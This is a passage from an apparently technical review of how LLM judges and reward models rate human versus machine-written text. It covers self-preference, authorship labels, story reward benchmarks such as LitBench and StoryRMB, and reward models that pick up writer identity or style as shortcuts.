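The polishing experiment is much stronger evidence than a comparison of human and machine papers, because better ideas or experiments can't explain the gain. But clear writing is a legitimate reason to give a paper a higher score, and many ICLR authors are not native speakers of English. No human reviewers graded the polished papers, so we don't know how much they would have raised the scores too.

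Li and colleagues also report that the LLM reviewers undervalued human papers about bias, risk and other critical topics. About 5% of the human papers never passed the threshold, even after five rounds of revision. Real ICLR reviewers had given these papers about 5 out of 10, and the conference accepted one. The human reviewers didn't rate the papers highly either, so the LLM reviewers may have been only slightly too harsh.

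### Feedback to programming students

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison, because people and an LLM judge graded all the same feedback to students, using the same rubric. The feedback was on 90 answers from an introductory Python course, where students had to explain in plain English what a piece of code does. Nine teaching assistants each wrote feedback on 30 of the answers, and OpenAI's o1 wrote feedback on all 90.

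The rubric gave up to two points for each of five qualities: acknowledging what the student got right, identifying a mistake, offering guidance, not giving away the answer and sounding conversational. Three researchers graded all 360 pieces of feedback without knowing the source, and the study used the median of their scores. o1 then graded all the feedback too.

People rated o1's feedback 8.50 out of 10 on average, compared with about 7.9 for the teaching assistants' feedback, and only two of the nine assistants scored higher than o1. As a judge, o1 scored its own feedback higher than people had, and the assistants' feedback lower. So o1 was right that its feedback was better on average, but it overstated the difference.

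o1's scores for the assistants don't fit the explanation that it widened the gap simply by spreading its scores more widely than people do. A wider spread would lower the weaker group's scores and raise the stronger group's without any bias toward a source. But people rated one assistant at 9.63 and another at 7.03, while o1 gave them roughly equal scores. It compressed the differences among human writers while exaggerating the difference between them and itself.

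Some of the disagreement may come from how the graders understood the rubric. The three researchers had helped design it and had discussed 60 examples before they graded the rest, while o1 had only the written version. The researchers agreed more with each other (a kappa of 0.55 to 0.58 on the total score) than with o1 (0.31 to 0.41). They may also have recognized some of o1's feedback, which averaged 61 words, while most of the assistants wrote between 17 and 37.

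### Separating self-preference from quality

Since o1 was both writer and judge, it might have favored its own text or machine text in general. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output above equally good output from other writers. It is hard to measure because a strong model often does write the better answer.

Questions with answers that a program can check help show whether a judge favors its own answers because they are right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models favor themselves more, but much of this preference is justified because their answers are correct. Judges wrongly favored their own answers mainly on questions they had trouble answering. Writing a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced these errors.

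A judge can wrongly favor its own answer without self-preference. If it can't solve a problem, it may approve a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) therefore compared how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. After this correction, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

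Most writing has no checkable answer, so Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human grades as the measure of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, people graded every answer, and the same nine models judged them. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

judge's score = a + b × human score + g × own + f × family + noise

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it. The values of a and b vary by judge, so leniency or a stretched scale isn't counted as favoritism. The coefficient g is the self-preference. If a is 0, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25, a judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.4 to an unrelated model's answer when people gave both 0.5.

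The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. These effects were small, but so were the differences between the models. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about the same size as the self-preference, roughly 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

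Noise in the human grades can make a judge seem to favor its own answers when it doesn't. Suppose a judge's scores exactly match the true quality, and its own answers average 4 while the others average 3. If noisy human grades reduce the fitted b from 1 to 0.5, the regression attributes half of the one-point gap to quality and half to self-preference. This is a concern here because the annotators' average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28. The researchers got similar results when they replaced the human grades with average scores from judges outside the family, which makes noise a less likely explanation.

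The regression also assumes that judges and people share any other biases. If a judge scores Markdown higher than people do, and also writes more of it, g will include that preference. The method can show that a judge overrates its own answers, but not that it recognizes them as its own.

With several writers and several judges, researchers can look for self-preference without human grades. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzes the results of Laurito and colleagues, who had the same five models write and judge. It subtracts each writer's general appeal and each judge's general taste for machine text, leaving the extra share of choices a writer gets when it is its own judge. For products, judges chose their own ads over human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' ads over human ones 77.5% of the time, an advantage of 1.3 percentage points for their own.

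Across products, papers and films, the self-preference advantage was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point advantage, so any self-preference was probably smaller than that. The five judges instead shared a preference for GPT-4's product ads, which each judge chose over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, a disclosed competing interest, but anyone can check the calculation against the public data.

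A preference for machine writing that is shared across models is harder to deal with than self-preference. A developer can avoid self-preference by using another company's model as the judge, but that model may also prefer machine writing.

Results for more recent models are mixed. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score 90 essays and reports by models from the three companies. After similar adjustments for writers and judges, Gemini scored its own family's texts 0.55 points too high on a ten-point scale and GPT scored its family's 0.34 too high, while Claude scored its family's 0.28 too low. With only three judges and no human grades, these figures are better evidence that the judges disagree than of which judges are wrong.

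### Judging material without style

If LLM judges prefer their own output because of its style, the preference should disappear when they can't see that style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* with ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. No model wrote any text, so the selections differed only in which sentences they contained. All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one.

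A simple classifier could still identify which model had made the selections 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than the other judges' selections, by as much as 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best, so Kimi's high ratings of them were reasonable.

After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found a self-preference of 0.18 points with all ten judges included. When they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it fell to 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

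The two excluded judges barely distinguished between selections, and gave at least 81% of their ratings on each quality to two neighboring scores. That is a reason to exclude them, though excluding inconvenient judges would normally be suspicious. Such narrow scoring can look like self-preference, because a judge that gives everything about a 6 will rate its own selections higher than the other judges do if those selections are weak. The researchers also analyzed all ten judges together, letting the size of the self-preference vary between them, and again found no significant effect.

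This result fits the idea that self-preference depends on style, but a list of sentences may simply give a judge too little to recognize. The experiment included no selections by people, so it can't show whether the judges' shared preference for machine text would disappear too.

### The effect of authorship labels

The judges in the experiments above weren't told who had written the texts. *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025) points out that the results of Laurito and colleagues therefore may not come from judges recognizing AI authorship. Experiments with author labels show how judges respond when a text is attributed to a human or an AI.

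Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with selections by another model that the judge had scored almost equally. They showed the judge each selection twice, labeled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of another language model. The label "your own" raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, whether or not it was true. Who had made the selection had no measurable effect. Most judges both raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's.

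The researchers repeated the test with research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in the same style. The "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so the label doesn't simply make a judge more generous.

To compare people's names with AI systems' names, Popov changed only a document's filename, for example to "Document_from_Sergey" or "Document_from_Claude". On the 90 machine texts, all three judges scored files with an AI system's name lower, by 0.11 to 0.13 points out of 10. On four texts that Popov had written without AI, the GPT and Gemini judges also scored the AI-labeled files lower, but Claude scored them higher. Effects on single documents were often much larger. Compared with a rival's label, a Claude label lowered the Claude judge's score for one text by 0.56 points and raised it for another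 by 0.75.

These results make it unlikely that judges favor machine text in blind tests because they recognize it as AI-written. Judges usually scored a text slightly lower when told that an AI system wrote it. A judge might raise the score of a text it recognizes as its own, but Żatuchin found that this effect could explain very little of the choices between human and machine descriptions. The shared preference more likely comes from the text itself.

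### How much of the preference is error

Where people judged the same material, the LLMs often picked the right source but favored it too strongly. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and, on average, o1's feedback, so only the LLMs' excess preference counts as error. For the abstracts, that excess was 17 points, with people preferring GPT-4's 61% of the time and the LLMs 78%. For product ads, the LLMs also picked the wrong source, because they strongly favored GPT-4's ads while people leaned toward the human ones.

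No part of the preference on the summaries is known to be an error. Style could account for most of the score gap on the papers, but only human grades for the polished versions would show how much of that was unjustified. The studies that compared judges with people used judges from 2023 to 2025. Popov tested current judges but had no human grades, so it is still unknown how far they overrate machine writing.

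## Judges and reward models for short stories

Fiction allows a more direct test of transfer than most kinds of writing, because Reddit readers have voted on a huge number of human-written stories. Researchers can train an evaluator on those votes, run it on machine-written stories, and check whether people agree with its choices.

### Training on Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) pairs stories written for the same premise on r/WritingPrompts, a forum where one user posts a premise and others answer it with stories. It counts the story with more upvotes in each pair as better.

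The researchers filtered the pairs because votes depend on more than quality. An older story has had more time to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and the totals had to differ by at least 25%. The longer story had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onward. ChatGPT was available by then, so a few test stories may not have been written by humans.

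The filtering made a difference. A small reward model trained on many more pairs, but without the rule about posting times, leveled off at about 65% agreement with the votes. With that rule but without the length balancing, it reached about 70% but used length as a shortcut, strongly preferring longer stories.

The best reward model, which had 8 billion parameters and was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and a small Llama judge reached 58%. Fein and colleagues also trained models that pick the better story instead of scoring each one. The best of these did about as well as the reward model, but models trained to write an explanation before answering reached only 72%.

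The researchers read 50 of the pairs to see what Reddit users preferred. The winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, and the losing ones were often dry or confusing. Grammatical errors rarely made the difference, so clean grammar is unlikely to be the main shortcut here, though it can be for an essay scorer.

### The transfer test

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o then wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. For each prompt, 10 to 13 of 46 American and British crowdworkers compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. They chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. In the preprint, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) reported a split of 57% to 41% and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance on this test.

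Fein and colleagues conclude that the reward model generalizes to machine stories. But 56.4% is a low score for such an easy comparison. Suppose that the model's scores and one reader's liking for the stories both follow a bell curve, with correlation r. If two stories are g standard deviations apart in score, the reader prefers the higher-scoring one with probability

P = Φ(g × r / √(2 × (1 − r²)))

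where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The numerator is the expected difference in liking, and the denominator is the spread caused by everything the score misses. Among 64 stories, the highest and lowest scores are typically about 4.7 standard deviations apart, while two neighbors in the middle of the ranking are about 0.04 apart. The table shows the expected agreement for a very weak evaluator and a moderately good one.

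| Stories compared | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of 64 | 57% | 85% |
| Two at random | 52% | 60% |
| Two neighbors in the middle | 50.1% | 50.3% |

The observed 56.4% is consistent with a correlation of about 0.05 with a single reader's taste. At that correlation, the model would be barely better than chance at choosing between two random stories.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) also found that a larger score gap better predicted which text a writer would prefer, using a different reward model that scores paragraphs from 1 to 10. A professional writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores were at most half a point apart, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart.

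The drop from 78% to 56.4% overstates how much worse the LitBench model performed. The 78% is agreement with the combined votes of many readers, while the 56.4% is agreement with individual readers, whose tastes differ. If 70% of readers preferred the same story in every pair, even a perfect evaluator would agree with individual readers only 70% of the time. Without knowing how often the 46 readers agreed with one another, we can't tell how close the model came to the best possible result. Two GPT models' stories for the same prompt are also probably closer in quality than stories by different Reddit users, which makes agreement lower, an effect called range restriction.

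The result is also imprecise, because there were apparently only 40 pairs. If support for the top-ranked story varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% interval would be about 49% to 64%.

### The same reward model on other writing

Chakrabarty and colleagues also assembled a benchmark of 4,729 pairs of texts from five collections, and Fein and colleagues ran their best reward model on it. The table compares that model's accuracy with other evaluators'. WQRM is Chakrabarty and colleagues' reward model, trained on AI-written paragraphs and versions of them edited by professional writers. Skywork is a general-purpose reward model.

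| Collection | Texts compared | LitBench model | GPT-4o | o3 | Skywork | WQRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style Mimic | Human and human | 67% | 48% | 68% | 34% | 67% |
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and machine | 50% | 8% | 68% | 90% | 100% |
| LAMP | Machine drafts and edited versions | 48% | 38% | 41% | 54% | 73% |
| Art or Artifice | Both human and machine | 47% | 56% | 85% | 68% | 81% |
| LM Arena | Machine and machine | 54% | 55% | 60% | 56% | 51% |

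The LitBench reward model was clearly better than chance only on Style Mimic, the one collection without machine text. Each pair in Style Mimic contains a passage by an award-winning author and a creative writing student's imitation of it. These passages are quite different from the Reddit fiction the model was trained on, so it could handle a new kind of human writing but not the machine text.

Fein and colleagues note that these collections also differ from theirs because they consist largely of edited drafts. This plausibly explains the results on LAMP, where the two texts may differ by only a few edits. LM Arena was hard for every evaluator. But WQRM and a commercial detector of AI text were right almost every time on Synthetic Mirror, so the differences there were easy to find.

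The human text counts as the better one in every Synthetic Mirror pair, so an evaluator's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it chose the human text. GPT-4o almost always chose the machine text, a stronger preference for machine writing than LLM judges showed when comparing product ads. Skywork, a reward model, chose the human text 90% of the time, so not all reward models favor machine writing.

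### Human and machine stories rated blind

Judges can go wrong when they score machine-written stories, not just when they choose between stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, used 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 machine stories, 20 from each of five late-2025 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions without knowing who had written them.

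The last column of the table shows how much more the judge favored machine stories than people did.

| Dimension | People, human stories | People, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories | Judge's extra preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 | +0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 | +0.23 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | −0.23 |
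| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 | +0.38 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 | +0.45 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 | +0.55 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 | +0.27 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | +0.26 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 | +0.45 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 | +0.17 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | −0.01 |

People's ratings differed significantly only for authenticity and elaboration, and both favored the machine stories. The judge significantly favored the machine stories on all 11 dimensions, and on six of them it gave every machine story a 5.

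Much of the judge's inflation of machine stories' scores comes from scoring all stories higher than people did. It scored human stories about 1.3 points higher on average, and machine stories only about 0.26 points more than that. On overall creativity, it showed no extra preference for machine stories, scoring them 0.10 points above human stories, while people scored them 0.11 points above. The judge's difference was statistically significant and people's was not (p = .569), mainly because the judge's scores hardly varied. But the machine stories had already reached the top of the scale, so a longer scale might have revealed a larger preference.

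The compression of scores is harder to justify, because an evaluator that gives every machine story a 5 for creativity can't rank them. Even e-rater, the essay-scoring engine, divided GPT-4o's essays between two scores. The judge's scores already varied less than people's on human stories. Based on the published standard errors, its creativity scores for those stories had a standard deviation of about 0.4, compared with 0.9 for people's scores. Some of the variation in people's scores is noise, since each story received only about 2.2 ratings.

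The judge wasn't good at ranking human stories either. Its agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, near 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.23 for creativity, 0.01 for surprise and highest for elaboration, at 0.31. Noise in people's ratings lowers all these figures. The judge's creativity scores also followed elaboration most closely, while people's followed qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. The judge may therefore have used detail as a shortcut feature.

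People's ratings could hide a real difference between the two groups of stories. All the stories were available in English and Italian, and 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read them in Italian was rating a human plot in a model's wording. The study also used only one judge model, which is considerably older than the models that wrote the machine stories.

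### Choosing between two machine-written texts

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators only on machine-written text, using human labels. Twenty models wrote responses to creative prompts in English and Chinese, covering fiction, poetry, scripts and several kinds of nonfiction. An automatic filter removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative enough to publish). The researchers kept 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores were at least a point apart.

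Four standard reward models, which output only a number, averaged 52.7% accuracy on these pairs, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%, where chance is 50%. The researchers conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors, and so do poorly once a filter has removed them.

They also report 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before deciding, but that is one model's score in one language. The three models of this kind averaged about 65% over both languages, and one scored 50.3% in Chinese. Reasoning didn't reliably help the LLM judges either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, which doesn't reason at length, scored 68.7%.

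The average for the four ordinary reward models also needs careful interpretation. One of them was built to grade mathematics, and its English results are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The average also obscures the result for RM-Mistral, one of the four, which reached 62.6% in English. That is well above chance for 1,200 pairs, so at least one of the models could tell the texts apart to some degree.

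Judging short stories is hard even with labels from professionals. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had screenwriters choose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs. The team then showed each pair to Gemini 2.5 Pro in both orders and kept the pairs where it agreed with the screenwriter both times. Only about 1,400 pairs remained, which is at most 35%, and random guessing would have kept 25%. The team also trained an evaluator on the screenwriters' choices and on other pairs where several LLMs agreed. It matched the screenwriters on 68% of 500 test pairs.

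### StoryRMB

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a benchmark that mixes stories written by humans and by machines. Each of its 1,133 items has a premise and four stories, and an evaluator is correct if it gives its highest score to the story labeled best. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Evaluator | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 66.3% |
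| Grok 3 | LLM judge | 62.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 56.8% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model | 49.7% |
| Skywork (27 billion parameters) | Reward model | 32.7% |
| WQRM | Reward model | 24.0% |
| InternLM2 (20 billion parameters) | Reward model | 21.3% |
| InternLM2 (7 billion parameters) | Reward model | 18.7% |
| QRM | Reward model | 14.9% |

WQRM chose the human text almost every time on Synthetic Mirror but did no better than guessing on StoryRMB. It was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, while StoryRMB's stories average about 3,000 words.

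An evaluator that does worse than chance must have a consistent preference for the wrong stories, and the way Xia and colleagues built the benchmark suggests which ones:

| Items | Stories | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 509 | One human, three machine | The human story, after annotators confirmed it was best |
| 394 | Four machine | Average scores from four LLMs, then a human check |
| 230 | Four machine | Human ranking, because the LLMs disagreed |

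The human story is the right answer in all 509 items that contain one. An evaluator that never picked a human story and guessed on the other items would score about 14%, close to QRM's result. Xia and colleagues report that existing reward models did much worse on items with a human story than on the others, and conclude that these models tend to prefer machine stories.

Whether that preference is a mistake depends on how reliable the labels are. Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was the best of the four and only asked annotators to confirm this, which encourages them to agree. They dropped 91 items where the annotators were unsure. In the creativity study, people who rated stories from the same forum without knowing their source saw little difference between human and machine writing. The two studies may not conflict, because their machine stories came from different models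 and differed in length. Still, StoryRMB would be more convincing if annotators had ranked all four stories without knowing which was human.

LLM scores also shaped the labels for the machine-only items. GLM-4.5, Qwen2.5-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 scored every machine story. If their rankings agreed, with an average Kendall's tau of at least 0.6, the average of their scores set the label. Annotators then checked the ranking, but it stood if they couldn't decide. This process produced 394 of the 624 machine-only labels, or 63%. An LLM judge may score well on these items partly because its preferences are similar to those of the LLMs that helped label them.

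That complicates a result from Xia and colleagues. They found that a widely used method of grading stories with an LLM picked the labeled story on 94% of the machine-only items, but on 54% of the items with a human story. Chance is 25% with four candidates, so the method did recognize many of the human stories.

The LLM votes can't account for all of the 94%, because even if the method got all 394 LLM-labeled items right, it would still have needed about 84% on the 230 that people ranked. That is far better than LLM judges did on the pairs from Ying and colleagues. The difference may be partly because each machine-only item contains stories by four different models. If one model usually writes the best story, an evaluator can do well by recognizing that model's work.

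### Why human-against-machine pairs made poor training data

Xia and colleagues also trained their own reward models, called StoryReward. They first used human stories as the chosen texts and machine stories as the rejected ones. Training converged quickly, but the model scored below 30% on StoryRMB. They think it relied on superficial differences in language and learned little about story quality.

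A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can learn to rank stories by a surface feature without learning anything about plot or character. The gradient that pushes two scores apart is proportional to 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.007 when the chosen story is 5 points ahead. If the surface feature is enough to separate nearly every pair, the model soon reaches such margins and training almost stops.

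The model probably learned differences peculiar to its training texts, such as the habits of the models that wrote the rejected stories, which would not help with stories by other models. It can't have learned a shortcut as general as "human writing is better," because that rule would have gotten all 509 items with a human story right, which is 45% of the benchmark, and the model scored below 30%. If it guessed on the machine-only items, it picked the human story at most 36% of the time.

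Xia and colleagues' solution was to use pairs in which both texts were machine-written. One LLM saw part of a human story and rewrote and extended it, while another worked without the human text. They counted the guided version as better. Because both versions have a machine style, style is much less useful for telling them apart, and they differ mostly in the plot and detail borrowed from the human writer. The researchers checked only 20 pairs to confirm that the guided version was better.

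They made about 10,000 pairs this way. Another 30,000 paired a human story with a version that an LLM had partly rewritten, for example by changing the ending. The rewritten version always counted as worse, even when the prompt asked for more vivid or poetic prose. These pairs could still teach a reward model to dislike machine style. In about 6,000 more, humans wrote both stories, and the more widely read one counted as better. For most of the rest, LLMs wrote both stories and another LLM chose the better one.

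The best version of StoryReward, built on the open model Qwen3 8B, scored 75.0% on StoryRMB. To see which kinds of training pairs mattered, the researchers replaced each kind in turn with pairs of stories by a larger and a smaller model, counting the larger model's story as better. Replacing the rewritten stories lowered accuracy to 69.4%, and replacing the guided continuations lowered it to 73.7%. Replacing the pairs of human stories didn't change it. Guided continuations avoid an approach that failed badly, but the gain of about a point from using them could be chance. The figures here are recalculated from the scores for the five categories of item, because the published averages don't quite match those scores.

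StoryReward's advantage came mainly from items that included a human story, and it lagged on those with only machine stories. But it did well in a separate test on machine stories. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and annotators ranked them. StoryReward and a rival reward model each picked one of the 16, and StoryReward's pick ranked below the rival's less than 30% of the time. Since the annotators were people, shared taste among LLMs can't explain the result.

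StoryReward may still rely on a shortcut, treating uneven sentence lengths as a sign of good writing. Xia and colleagues measured the kurtosis of sentence lengths, which is high when some sentences are far shorter or longer than the rest. It was 12% higher in the stories StoryReward picked than in those labeled best, and 13% higher on the items it got wrong. They suspect StoryReward learned this shortcut from the human stories in its training data.

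## Reward models that respond to which model wrote a text

In the story experiments, some reward models usually rejected the human text, while others almost always picked it. A reward model receives no information about who wrote a text, so these preferences must come from differences between human and machine writing. Language models also differ from one another in style, and a reward model can respond to those differences.

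### Reward scores as a detector of machine text

Lee, Tack and Shin (2024), in *ReMoDetect*, used a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the DeBERTa network, to detect AI-written text. They had it score human stories and GPT-4 stories without retraining it for this test, and treated a higher score as a sign that GPT-4 was the author.

They measured success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. It is 50% if the scores are unrelated to the source and 100% if every machine text scores higher than every human text.

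The reward model's AUROC was 92.8%. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of the same width, GPT-4's stories scored about two standard deviations higher on average. Fast-DetectGPT, a machine-text detector, reached 96.1% on the same stories.

The reward model found stories easier than news or biomedical writing. It averaged 79.0% across all three, but only about 72% across the last two. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts, it detected 16.7% of GPT-4's texts. Lee and colleagues suggest that the score gap is smaller for biomedical text because developers do less preference training on expert writing. Three larger reward models also tended to score machine stories above human ones.

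Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, tested the same DeBERTa model on a broader benchmark, with machine texts from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2. Its AUROC was between 70% and 73% on the three main tests. Two reward models from the GRM family had AUROCs between 45% and 51%, so they barely distinguished human from machine text, and one tended to rate human text slightly higher.

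Reward models therefore don't generally favor machine text. Most of them are trained on comparisons between machine responses, which may explain why their scores for human text disagree.

### Better writing or a familiar style

Lee and colleagues propose that GPT-4's stories score high because developers train language models to write what people prefer, which gives the models' texts higher predicted preferences than human writing. They compare this to a Go program that beats human experts because its developers trained it to win. Alternatively, the reward model may have learned to recognize the style that preference training produces, and may reward that style even when the text is no better.

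Neither study collected human grades for the texts, so neither shows which explanation is right. In the creativity study, people rated human and machine stories about equally. If people also rated GPT-4's stories about equal to human ones, a gap of two standard deviations would be mostly error. But the machine stories in the creativity study came from later models, so people might rate GPT-4's differently.

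Researchers could test this directly with blind human grades for the same texts. They could reuse the regression for self-preference, replacing the term for whether the judge wrote the text with one for whether a machine did. If machine texts still earned higher rewards than human texts with the same grade, and noise in the grades couldn't explain the difference, the reward model would be rewarding the style itself.

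Another test would be to change a text's style but not its content, and see whether people's grades and the reward move together. A third would use models that have had no preference training. Lee and colleagues tested one such model, a version of OLMo 7B trained only on example answers, and their detector recognized its texts with an AUROC of 94% to 99%. But they had already trained the detector to separate ChatGPT's answers from human ones, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary reward models.

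The detection method that Liu and colleagues propose gives some support to the style explanation. It uses a chat model and the base model from which its developers made it:

score = log(probability under the chat model / probability under the base model)

A text scores high if the developers' tuning made it more likely. If the developers used reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model, this score in theory equals the reward that the tuning maximized, up to scaling and a constant. With a small pair of Llama 3.2 models, the score's AUROC was 97% to 98% on the main tests, far above that of the ordinary reward models. The AUROC was 99.4% on text by Llama 2 70B, an older model from the same company.

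A score that measures what tuning changed can separate human from machine text even if no one has judged those texts. How well it does this depends heavily on the pair of models. The AUROC was 85% to 88% with Gemma 2 2B and about 75% with Qwen2.5 1.5B.

Liu and colleagues also tested it on human texts that software had altered. When the software had paraphrased the texts or translated them into another language and back, the AUROC was still 94% to 96%. It fell to 85% when an LLM had polished them, which the researchers attribute to polished texts getting higher rewards than the originals. As with the polished papers in the peer-review simulation, nobody graded the two versions, so style may not account for the whole gain in reward.

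### Learning which model usually wins

Preference data often contains responses from several language models, and some models' responses win more often than others'. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) examines what reward models learn from such data. Its main source is PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people from 38 countries. In the first turn, a user saw up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models and scored each from 1 to 100. The model whose response scored highest then wrote the responses for the rest of the conversation. The dataset gave about 58,000 pairs of responses.

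The researchers trained 25 reward models from the same small Llama model, using the Bradley-Terry loss and overlapping subsets of the data. Each pair was used to train 20 of the models and held out from the other five. The researchers kept each user's pairs together, so those five models had seen none of that user's choices.

For each pair, they compared the probability that the two groups of reward models gave to the human choice:

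memorization = average probability if trained on the pair − average probability if not

This is called counterfactual memorization, because it compares a reward model with what it would have been if it hadn't been trained on the pair. If the two averages are 0.90 and 0.85, memorization is 0.05, and the reward models could mostly have learned the answer from other pairs. If they are 0.90 and 0.30, memorization is 0.60, and the reward models got the answer right mostly because they were trained on that pair.

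The researchers then trained a small network to predict these quantities from properties of each pair, including length, politeness, emotion, the gap between the user's two scores, and which language models had written the responses. They used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction among the properties. The identity of the responding models had the largest average effect on memorization, at 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the gap in user scores. It also had the largest effect on the probabilities for both trained and held-out pairs.

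The reward models were not given the names of the language models, but they could recognize each language model by its style. A simple example shows why training would encourage this. Suppose model A beats model B in 80% of their pairs, and their styles are easy to tell apart. A reward model that learns only to tell the styles apart can score A's responses 1.39 points higher than B's, which amounts to predicting an 80% chance that A wins in every pair. Its average loss is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing, and it picks the right response in 80% of pairs without judging the quality of any of them.

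In the remaining 20%, this reward model gives the human choice a probability of only 0.2. If one of these pairs is in the training data, repeated training might raise that probability to 0.7 by fitting the reward model to details of that pair. Memorization would then be 0.5. For a pair that A won, the probability might rise from 0.8 to 0.9, and memorization would be 0.1.

The results for PRISM fit this account. The reward models ranked the 21 language models much as users did, with a Kendall's tau between 0.81 and 0.85. When a generally preferred model lost to a less popular one, the reward models did only moderately worse on pairs they had trained on but much worse on unseen pairs, especially if the winner was one of the least popular models. They also did worse when the same language model had written both responses, which removes the author as a clue.

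An evaluator is supposed to judge the response it is given. A model's record is a reasonable way to predict the winner when nothing else is known, but it doesn't help when the model is new or when all the responses come from the same model.

Whether model identity matters most depends on the measure. By itself, model identity explained only 2% of the variance in memorization, compared with 21% for the gap in user scores. It explained 12% of the variance in the probabilities for held-out pairs and 27% for trained pairs. The network could have combined model identity with other properties in ways that make its effect look larger. These results are also only associations, and each pair's memorization is a noisy estimate because the held-out average uses only five reward models.

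The researchers also made three passes through the data, more than a developer would, to study memorization. Accuracy on held-out pairs peaked at about 65% after the first pass and fell to 63% after the third. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

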